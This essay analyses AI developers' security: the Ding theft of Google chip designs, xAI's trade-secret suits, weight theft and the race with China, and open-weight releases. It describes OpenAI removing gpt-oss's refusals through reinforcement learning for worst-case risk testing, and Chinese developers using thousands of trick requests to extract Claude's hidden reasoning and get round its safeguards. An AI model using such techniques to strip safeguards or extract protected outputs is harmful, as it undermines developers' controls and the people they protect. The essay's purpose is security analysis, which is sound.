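Criminal trials leave a better record than staff warnings, which often depend on one person's memory. At trial, prosecutors have to prove what an employee took, and the employee can contest it. The fullest record of a theft from an AI developer concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who copied more than a thousand confidential files from Google.

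Ding's case and similar cases involve trade secrets, meaning valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Chip designs, source code and business plans can qualify as well as model weights, so a headline about "stolen AI" may not refer to a stolen model.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had legitimate access to confidential documents about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied material into another program on his work laptop, saved it in a new format and uploaded the new files, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

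Prosecutors sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories, none of which includes model weights. Three cover Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and their machines and software. Two cover Google's systems for GPUs, the AI chips it buys from another company, and two cover a network card that moves data quickly between machines.

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese startup, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the next winter in China, where he met investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and that November he circulated a document proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

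On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, this time from China to a second personal account. Google noticed within six days. Ding told its investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He then downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

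Google did not find the earlier uploads until it searched Ding's network history, 19 months after the first upload. It made the search after learning, around 29 December, that Ding had appeared at a Beijing investor conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. The 2025 version raised this to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

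In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft. He saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

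Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus, and three MiraclePlus affiliates. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says the department accuses them of taking part in or supporting the theft. The sanctions are a government decision that no court has had to review.

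The August ruling weakens the case as evidence that China's government is stealing from AI developers. An FBI official had called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, but the economic espionage part of the verdict no longer stands. Ding applied to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai that rewards people who bring expertise to China, and his company planned to sell to state bodies. This remaining evidence shows that the Chinese state was a likely customer, but it isn't enough to show that governments are trying to steal weights.

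### Xuechen Li, xAI and OpenAI

xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It accused him of stealing its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Li had already accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI* reports that xAI said it detected the copying through routine monitoring on 11 August.

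xAI also said that Li confessed in meetings and in a handwritten note. He later handed over devices, but, on xAI's account, he had changed the password to an important account and failed to disclose others, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a restraining order. He objected that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case.

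Judge Rita Lin issued the order the same day. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for inspection and barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. Lin gave him a chance to object on grounds of self-incrimination. The order was to run until 7 October 2025, when Lin planned to consider a longer injunction. The confession is xAI's allegation, and the order does not establish that Li stole anything, because judges grant such orders on an early look at the evidence.

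xAI then sued OpenAI. It complained that eight employees had left for OpenAI in quick succession and that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material, according to Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI Motion to Dismiss Granted*. OpenAI (2025) called xAI's theories "meritless" in its answer to the court.

Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. xAI asked for six months to investigate further. Lin refused, saying xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

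In June, Lin dismissed a revised complaint and did not allow xAI to amend it again. Lin reasoned that asking new hires about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI had also failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets, as Moreno (2026) explains in *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

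Lin wrote in February that Li and Fraiture "transferred xAI's source code onto their personal devices", as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint generally assumes that its factual claims are true, so the rulings don't establish what the two men took.

### What the cases involved

Another trade secrets dispute involves two companies that label data for AI developers, so it is less directly about the developers themselves. In April 2026, a judge barred the company that had hired its rival's employee from using or destroying information it had allegedly obtained, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions recent cases at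 chip firms, including the detention of an Nvidia employee in Taiwan, but these concern the smuggling or export of hardware.

| Case | Material at issue | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Ding, formerly of Google | Chip, data centre and network designs | Convicted of theft, acquitted of espionage; appealing |
| Li, formerly of xAI | Source code | Allegation; temporary restraining order in September 2025 |
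| xAI against OpenAI | Source code and other confidential material | Dismissed in June 2026, with no leave to amend |
| Two data-labelling companies | Confidential information and data | Allegation; preliminary injunction in April 2026 |

Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking weights, and published accounts of xAI's claims describe source code and other confidential material rather than weights. The difference matters because weights are much larger and take longer to send. The evidence at Ding's trial covered a little over 2,000 pages. Even if each page were one megabyte, sending them all at ten megabits per second would take less than half an hour, while sending two terabytes of weights would take more than 18 days.

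Limits on outgoing data that would slow the theft of model weights would not have stopped Ding, and his case is much better evidence about the protection of designs than about the protection of weights. Source code falls between designs and weights. It could help a thief run stolen weights or train a new model, but it does not contain what the model has learned.

### What failed at Google

Google had many of the ordinary precautions that RAND's SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, is supposed to improve on. Its loss of chip designs is therefore a useful test of those precautions, although it did not break SL3 itself, which applies to weights.

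Google gave access to the secrets only to employees who needed them for their work, including Ding. He could open the documents on his laptop and copy them without anyone's approval. For model weights, SL3 would require that more than one person approve sensitive actions and that staff use software that resists copying.

Google also logged file transfers and had a system for detecting data leaving its network. The logs contained a year of uploads, but Google didn't discover them until the employee's appearance on stage in Beijing gave it a reason to investigate him. A good insider-threat programme, which SL3 requires, would look for such patterns before an employee came under suspicion.

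A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days in December 2023 while Ding was in China. Google had a check that could have exposed this, because it flagged an account in use in one place while its owner's badge was scanned in another. The indictment does not say whether the check produced an alert. Google's simplest failure was accepting Ding's signed assurance on 8 December, after it had caught him uploading files. If Google had then searched his earlier transfers, it would have found the other files three weeks sooner.

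Prosecutors described Google's precautions as "reasonable measures", which the law requires for information to count as a trade secret. They therefore had to present Google's security in a favourable light. A company can meet this requirement and still be far below SL3.

### Why counting thefts is misleading

The public cases at Google and xAI don't show that these companies have worse security than developers without a public case. Suppose insiders steal ten times from each of two developers. If one developer notices six of the thefts and the other notices one, the first will appear to have had six times as many thefts only because it was more watchful. A developer may also keep a theft private by settling quietly, or by not suing because it decides a lawsuit would reveal too much.

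Cases that reach court also overrepresent clumsy thieves. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The judge also found that Ding never used the documents to build a product, which his lawyers cited when seeking home confinement, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). If Ding had stopped in May 2023 and left quietly, Google might never have known. An insider working for an intelligence service would have professional help avoiding his mistakes.

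Some victims discover a theft when a competitor's product looks suspiciously like their own, but even then the theft is difficult to prove. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a suit by WeRide, a self-driving company, against former executives who had allegedly copied its code. WeRide could not directly compare its code with the rival's, so its expert argued that the rival could not have developed its system independently. If a government ran stolen weights in secret, the developer would have no product to examine and would probably have to detect the act of copying.

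The time it takes to detect a theft is more informative than the number of thefts. Google caught Ding's last upload within six days but missed the earlier ones for as long as 19 months. This suggests that its monitoring could work but had poor coverage, at least in 2022 and 2023. Few developers have had to publish even this much information about how quickly they detect theft.

### What lawsuits reveal about belief

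A developer that goes to court over stolen files clearly values them, but it would do so whether or not its leaders expected AI to cause a catastrophe. Google's earlier dispute over self-driving cars followed much the same course as Ding's case. Anthony Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets from that project and received 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. His sentence was longer than Ding's.

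xAI's suits have an even plainer commercial explanation. OpenAI already builds frontier models, so giving it xAI's code would add little to the danger of a catastrophe, but could cost xAI its advantage over a competitor. xAI also asked a court to block a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data, as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026) recount in *Trade Secrets 2026*. The court refused. A company that fights to keep such information private is protecting its business, whatever else its leaders believe. The likelihood ratio for a trade secret lawsuit is therefore close to one, and it should barely change an observer's estimate.

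The theft from Google is more useful to the debate because Google clearly wanted to keep its chip designs secret. They were meant to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Google is one of the world's richest companies and had a strong reason to protect these files, yet it overlooked a year of copying. This suggests that weak security is fairly common even among companies that care about what they might lose, so a developer's weak security is weaker evidence that it doesn't believe its models are dangerous.

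The comparison is limited because Google stood to lose part of a commercial lead. A leader who expects a stolen model to help kill millions of people should take more care than a commercial lead warrants. Developers have also had the details of Ding's method since March 2024, so surprise is now a weak excuse for gaps like those in Anthropic's monitoring of its staff.

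## Weight security and the argument for racing China

Wanting to stay ahead of foreign governments gives a company's leader a reason to protect a model from them, even if the leader doesn't fear a catastrophe. Leaders of American AI companies often say that democracies must lead China in AI, and they use this to argue for building quickly and for keeping advanced chips out of China. But that lead would last only as long as China couldn't copy the models. If a company makes this argument and leaves its weights exposed to Chinese spies, observers can reasonably doubt its claims about both the race and the danger.

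### What executives have said about China

Sam Altman of OpenAI argued in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that either the United States and its allies would shape AI or authoritarian governments would, and that the American lead was not guaranteed.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made this argument more often and in more detail. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, said that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips. He argued that if China could get that many chips, there would be two AI powers, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it couldn't,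 the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves for a while, and their lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI.

A year later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. In the same essay, he saw no reason to give China's AI industry "a giant boost" while it was still several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He thought democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe (Semafor, *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*). That month at Davos, he compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey, 2026, *Anthropic CEO*). In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it "essential" that the US and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist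 Party.

Amodei wants the United States to have a lead over China partly so that American developers can slow down. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the two countries were level, neither would dare to be careful. With a two-year lead, which he thought was the most anyone could hope for, American developers might spend six months making their models safe and still be ahead. His September 2026 call for a global slowdown used the same reasoning. He warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and wanted to keep the chip restrictions while also seeking China's cooperation, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The day after he published it, President Trump made a simpler argument for racing, that "whoever wins AI, wins," and played down calls for a slowdown.

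### The assumption that a lead will keep

In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei called export controls the most important factor in whether China would match the United States. He did not discuss whether China might steal the models. But if China could copy each new model soon after an American company trained it, the company's progress would also speed up China.

When ChinaTalk asked Amodei about open models, he said he did not want a very powerful model to reach China through theft or publication. He thought keeping states from stealing the most powerful models for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible. It would take help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves, which would get better at defending computers. He added that much of the thinking behind Anthropic's planned security levels had been about competition with China.

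Amodei's strategy still depends on a lead that weight theft can't erase, but since February 2026 Anthropic has no longer promised to achieve protection against state-level attackers on its own.

### How much lead a theft would leave

Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a rival state, so that without theft the rival would match each model nine months after the developer finished it. The developer finishes training one model in month 0 and the next in month 12. The rival steals the first model's weights in month 3.

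How much the theft of a model's weights matters depends on the thief's computing power. A rival with plenty of it can run many copies of the model, train it further, and progress as fast as the developer did. If the rival has little, it can run some copies but can't reach the next model any sooner than it would have without the theft.

| | Rival has the first model | Rival matches the next model | Developer's lead in the next model |
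|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Month 9 | Month 21 | 9 months |
| One theft, ample computing power | Month 3 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| One theft, little computing power | Month 3 | Month 21 | 9 months |
| The rival also steals the next model after three months | Month 3 | Month 15 | 3 months |

The rival would probably fall between the ample and little cases. Stealing the model would help it get the next model sooner only if it could make the developer's year of progress in less than 18 months. Otherwise it would have got there as quickly without stealing anything.

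The numbers also show how a theft would affect Amodei's plan. If the developer delays its next model by six months for safety work, it finishes in month 18, still three months ahead of the rival if there has been no theft. If a rival with ample computing power has stolen the weights, the developer finishes three months behind. A leader who wants a lead in order to slow down therefore needs security even more than one who only wants to win.

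Nine months is close to the actual gap. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The date of the theft is invented, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows how soon China could steal a new model, or whether it already has.

### Chips, know-how and speed

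Executives who put chips before security have a good case if China has little computing power. Anthropic argued in its May paper that it does. The paper cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would reach 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Amodei has pointed out that enough chips let a country make "model after model", while a stolen file contains just one.

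The 4% figure leaves out the chips that Chinese developers smuggle in or rent in foreign data centres. Anthropic gives this access to chips as one reason those developers have stayed close. The figure also matters less for some uses than for others. If an American company ran a million copies of a model and a thief had 4% of its computing power, the thief could run 40,000. That is too few to transform a large economy, but enough for an enormous team of hackers. A rival that stole every new model also wouldn't need chips for training.

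Chip controls and weight security therefore protect the same lead, and each matters more when the other is failing. An executive who thinks the US government is about to let China buy far more chips should worry more about theft, because those chips would move China towards the "ample" row of the table.

A thief might also fail to catch up because it lacks the developer's know-how. Amodei told ChinaTalk that running a stolen model was not very difficult but that using it to develop the next one was "substantially more difficult", because the developer had built it for different machines. That would slow most thieves, but it is less reassuring about China, where, by Amodei's account, DeepSeek's talented engineers had produced a model close to American ones only seven to ten months older.

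Some people also object that security slows AI development too much. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on LessWrong, makes the less familiar point that protection against states would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research, so a leader who wants time for safety work has to account for both slowdowns.

In the example, as a rough estimate, security that slowed the developer by 10% would take about 1.2 months off its lead every year, while one theft by a rival with ample computing power would take off six months. Security therefore helps preserve the lead only if it lowers the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points. That is a modest reduction if the company would otherwise be very likely to lose its weights, but an impossible one if the chance of theft was only 15% to begin with. If the rival has too little computing power to build on what it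 steals, the theft doesn't reduce the developer's lead in the next model, and the case for security depends on what the rival could do with the stolen model.

So a leader who wants to beat China can neglect security without contradiction if they think theft is unlikely or expect chip controls to hold. The American companies' public statements make it hard to attribute the first view to them, and Amodei's complaints about smuggling and chip sales are in some tension with the second.

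Weak security combined with great speed fits a race among American companies much better than a race against China. If China steals a model from OpenAI, OpenAI's position against Anthropic and Google hardly changes, whereas a 10% slowdown would hurt it immediately. A company that cared mainly about its American competitors would behave as these companies do. It would still have reasons to talk about China, because the threat of a Chinese lead is a useful argument against regulation at home. This doesn't prove that the executives are insincere about China, since someone who believes in both races can easily give more weight to the domestic one, which affects quarterly results.

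### Aschenbrenner's case for security first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, believes in racing China at least as strongly as the executives do, but unlike them, he puts security first. In Situational Awareness, he wrote that almost nothing else the United States did on competition or safety would matter unless it fixed security soon.

He thought the government had its efforts the wrong way round. By his rough estimate, export controls made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese developers. Over the following years, stolen American methods could be worth as much to them as a cluster ten to a hundred times larger. If so, a country that restricts chips while its companies leak their research is giving back more than it withholds. (His comparison is about research ideas, not weights.)

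Aschenbrenner's worst case does involve weights. He feared that China would steal a model capable of doing AI research just as such models began to improve themselves. Even if China had been far behind, it could immediately use the stolen model for research. Any American lead would disappear, and both sides would then race through the most dangerous stage of development. This is the "ample computing power" row with much higher stakes. Aschenbrenner expected China to have enough computing power because he thought it might be able to build the largest data centres more easily than America could. He and Anthropic disagree about China's access to chips and electricity as much as they disagree about espionage.

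Aschenbrenner cites the atomic bomb as a historical precedent. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. The next year a German physicist measured graphite incorrectly, and with no American result to correct the error, the German project chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this choice doomed the project. The story is good evidence that secrecy can preserve a lead, but Fermi withheld one research result, which is easier to withhold than a product with millions of users.

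Aschenbrenner answered the objection that security slows companies down by arguing that they would face the delay anyway. He expected officials to impose a security crackdown once they understood the stakes, and he argued that a company that had improved its security gradually would then lose much less time than one starting from nothing. He also thought that China had not yet made AI its spies' top priority, so American companies only had to stay a step ahead of its growing effort.

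That effort may well be growing. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that put Chinese infrastructure at risk. Chen didn't accuse anyone of using them against China, and naming a model isn't evidence of trying to steal it. But his ministry is China's main intelligence service, and it now has a defensive reason as well as a competitive one to want a copy.

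Aschenbrenner's forecasts are hard to score. In June 2024 he predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within two years, and that they would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. A seven-month gap is far smaller than that. Secrets may have leaked, but Chinese researchers may also have made the same discoveries or learned a great deal from American models' answers.

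### Copying by distillation in 2026

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, and said that China's leaders tacitly encouraged it without directing it. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

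The ministry is right that distillation is common. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, testified in the Senate in April that Google distils its larger Gemini models to make Gemini Flash, and that academics distil companies' models for research. The agencies objected to the scale and the concealment.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them:

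| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Together that is about 190 million exchanges. In February, Anthropic disclosed just over 16 million, according to Just Security. The totals cover different periods, and developers did not train on every exchange. Zhipu, for example, used most of its requests to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed their own customers' questions to Claude, then saved at least some of the replies for training.

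The developers mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps it works through before it answers. Anthropic hides these steps or shows only a summary, so the developers looked for tricks to extract them. One developer tried more than 12,000 requests to see which would work, then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

### Whether distillation makes theft less important

For models that anyone can pay to use, it probably does, at least in the race. Suppose the rival in the example could use distillation to match the first model by month 6 instead of month 9. Stealing the weights in month 3 would then gain it three months instead of six. A company that already loses much of its lead through its answers has less left to lose through its weights. (The seven-month average may already reflect this, since the copying began in 2024 at the latest.)

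But a distilled model is an imitation. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that the copiers could make similar models and sell them for less, but could not reproduce the full abilities of American models. Developers can also make distillation harder. Anthropic bans accounts and blocks suspicious requests, and Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable 5's hacking abilities because the safeguards spoiled its results. It turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose protections it judged weaker.

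Stolen weights would remove all of these obstacles. The thief could query the model on its own machines as often as it liked, see the full reasoning, and use the answers to train its own models. Because theft would make distillation more effective, a company worried about distillation also has a reason to worry about theft.

Theft is also the only way to get abilities that a company doesn't offer to the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which only invited users can reach. This is slightly less reassuring because the public Fable 5 has the same weights, and CyberScoop reports that the agencies named Fable 5 among the models Moonshot had distilled. Outsiders can't collect answers from an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2. As companies keep their best models to themselves more often, more of their lead depends on weight security.

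Distillation is a poorer substitute for theft when the copier is a terrorist group, because the group would need a good model of its own to train and the skill to train it. But Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of the copied answers concern those subjects. A leader who fears catastrophe should therefore want to stop both distillation and theft, and stopping distillation would not excuse neglecting weight security.

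### What executives ask the government for

Executives who talk about China mostly ask for export controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic urged Washington in July 2026 to tighten them, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. These requests are weak evidence of sincerity because export controls place little burden on the developers. Nvidia loses the sales, and American developers may even find chips easier to buy. A legal duty to protect weights from spies, by contrast, would impose expense and delay on the developers.

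Some executives have asked for security too. In his 2024 article, Altman put it first on his list of what America needed to keep its lead, ahead of data centres and power, and mentioned hackers stealing model weights. But he presented it as a job for the industry, and almost two and a half years later reviewers still rated OpenAI's security at or just below SL3. Amodei went further in June 2026 and asked for binding rules on weight security, which counters the charge that he wants the government to restrict only other people's businesses.

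Amodei's requests about chips are still much more exact than his requests about security. In early 2025 he named a particular Nvidia chip, the H20, that he wanted the government to ban. In June 2026 he asked for "strong security standards" without naming a security level or a deadline for developers to reach it.

ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a sceptical newsletter article, complains that the decisive period in Anthropic's warnings has moved from 2026–2027 to 2028. The change is a fair reason to doubt the forecasts, but it makes the lack of security harder to explain. If Amodei believed in January 2025 that the contest might be decided in 2026 or 2027, he had reason to want protection against China ready by then. The later date has given Anthropic more time to build that protection, and the company still doesn't have it.

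## Open-weight releases by developers that warn of catastrophe

Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone, including every government and gang, while a thief who copies them gives them to only one government or gang. So when a developer's leader warns that AI could cause a catastrophe and then releases a model's weights, the contradiction seems even plainer than it does with weak security.

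Whether an open-weight release contradicts a developer's warnings of catastrophe depends on the model. Relevant factors include how far the model was behind the best of its time, whether it fell below the developer's own danger threshold, and what the developer tested before releasing it. A developer cannot recall a published model, just as it cannot recall a stolen one.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI published two open-weight models on 5 August 2025, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, is about 65 gigabytes and runs on a single high-end AI chip.

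Checking whether an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests reveals little about its risks, because people can retrain it. OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could before publishing it, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes. The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

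They first removed the model's refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Afterward, the model refused almost none of these requests and kept its general abilities.

For biology, the researchers then trained the model to search the web and gave it expert material, including laboratory procedures that another OpenAI model had altered to include errors for it to find. The trained model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025, by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it roughly matched o3 on average and beat the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 by about three to five points.

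The attempt to turn gpt-oss into a better hacker mostly failed. After training on 264 hacking challenges, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 could complete an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than a lack of hacking skill.

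OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching the retrained model, and that the release would therefore add little to the biological capability of models people could already download. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent.

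A company that feared what its models could do would want to run this kind of test before publishing one, so the release fits OpenAI's warnings well. But the retrained gpt-oss was closer to High than "below High" suggests. It was about as good as o3, which OpenAI had released only three months before it began to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. The retrained model was therefore only a few months behind one that OpenAI thought needed stronger protection.

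The comparison with other open models also becomes less reassuring each time a developer uses it. If every new release scores three points higher than the best open model before it, ten releases add 30 points, even though no single release makes much difference. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider a model's absolute danger. They also thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that safe releases would then need new methods.

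### xAI's older Grok models

Elon Musk has compared the danger of AI with that of nuclear weapons since 2014. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause for six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. A year later his company xAI published the weights of Grok-1 as a 318-gigabyte download. xAI described the model as trained on a large amount of text and "not fine-tuned for any particular task" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Grok-1 code and model weights release*). If so, the model probably refused few requests even before anyone modified it.

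In August 2025 xAI published Grok 2.5, which Musk called its "best model last year" (Jiang, *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*). He promised that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. In February 2026 he confirmed that xAI still planned to publish it. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) describes a pattern in which xAI opens each generation once newer ones are stable.

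In the same month that xAI published Grok 2.5's weights, it said that its newest model, Grok 4, had dangerous capabilities. It kept Grok 4's weights private, which was consistent with that statement. Publishing Grok 2.5 probably added very little danger, because better open models, including gpt-oss, were already available.

xAI's testing is harder to defend, because neither Grok release came with anything like OpenAI's retraining experiments. Outsiders have to infer from Grok 2.5's age that it fell below xAI's danger threshold. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry lists the final weights but no training code. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* notes that earlier versions of Grok had produced hateful and conspiratorial answers. A modest test would have cost xAI little compared with training the model, and one would expect someone with Musk's fears to insist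 on it.

xAI did attach a licence. It restricts commercial use and forbids people from using the model to train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Those terms protect xAI from competitors who obey the law, but they would not deter a terrorist. Licences have failed against states too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, point out that people allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

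### Meta's change of emphasis

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was for years the best-known defender of open release among the heads of large American developers. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that large institutions running them could hold smaller bad actors in check. He also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because Chinese spies were skilled, a model could fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies were far from being able to prevent such theft.

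If he was right, publishing a model gives China little that it couldn't already take. But publishing gives the model to terrorists and criminals too, who are much less able to steal it. The argument also holds only while security stays weak, so it supports improving security as much as it supports giving up on secrecy.

Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold back a model if a change in its abilities made release irresponsible. By July 2025, after Meta had begun spending heavily on a new superintelligence laboratory, this exception was becoming part of the company's public position. Zuckerberg wrote that month that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

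Greater concern about danger would explain this, but so would Meta's commercial interests. In 2024 Zuckerberg pointed out that giving models away did not undercut Meta's business, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to them. Meta has since spent far more on its models, which gives it more reason not to release them.

Meta's handling of Llama 4 makes the safety explanation a little harder to accept. The models, released in April 2025, were Meta's most advanced at the time, though they did worse than expected. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* reports that Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against Meta's safety framework, though the framework did not commit it to publishing one. Meta may have tested the models privately and found them well below its thresholds. But the case is weaker evidence about hypocrisy than the others, because Zuckerberg has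 not been among the leaders who warn most strongly of catastrophe.

### Moonshot's Kimi models

The Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights within days. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) called it a "Mythos-level model", a reference to Anthropic's Mythos models, which are known for their hacking ability. A week later, four days before the weights were due, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the Mythos models.

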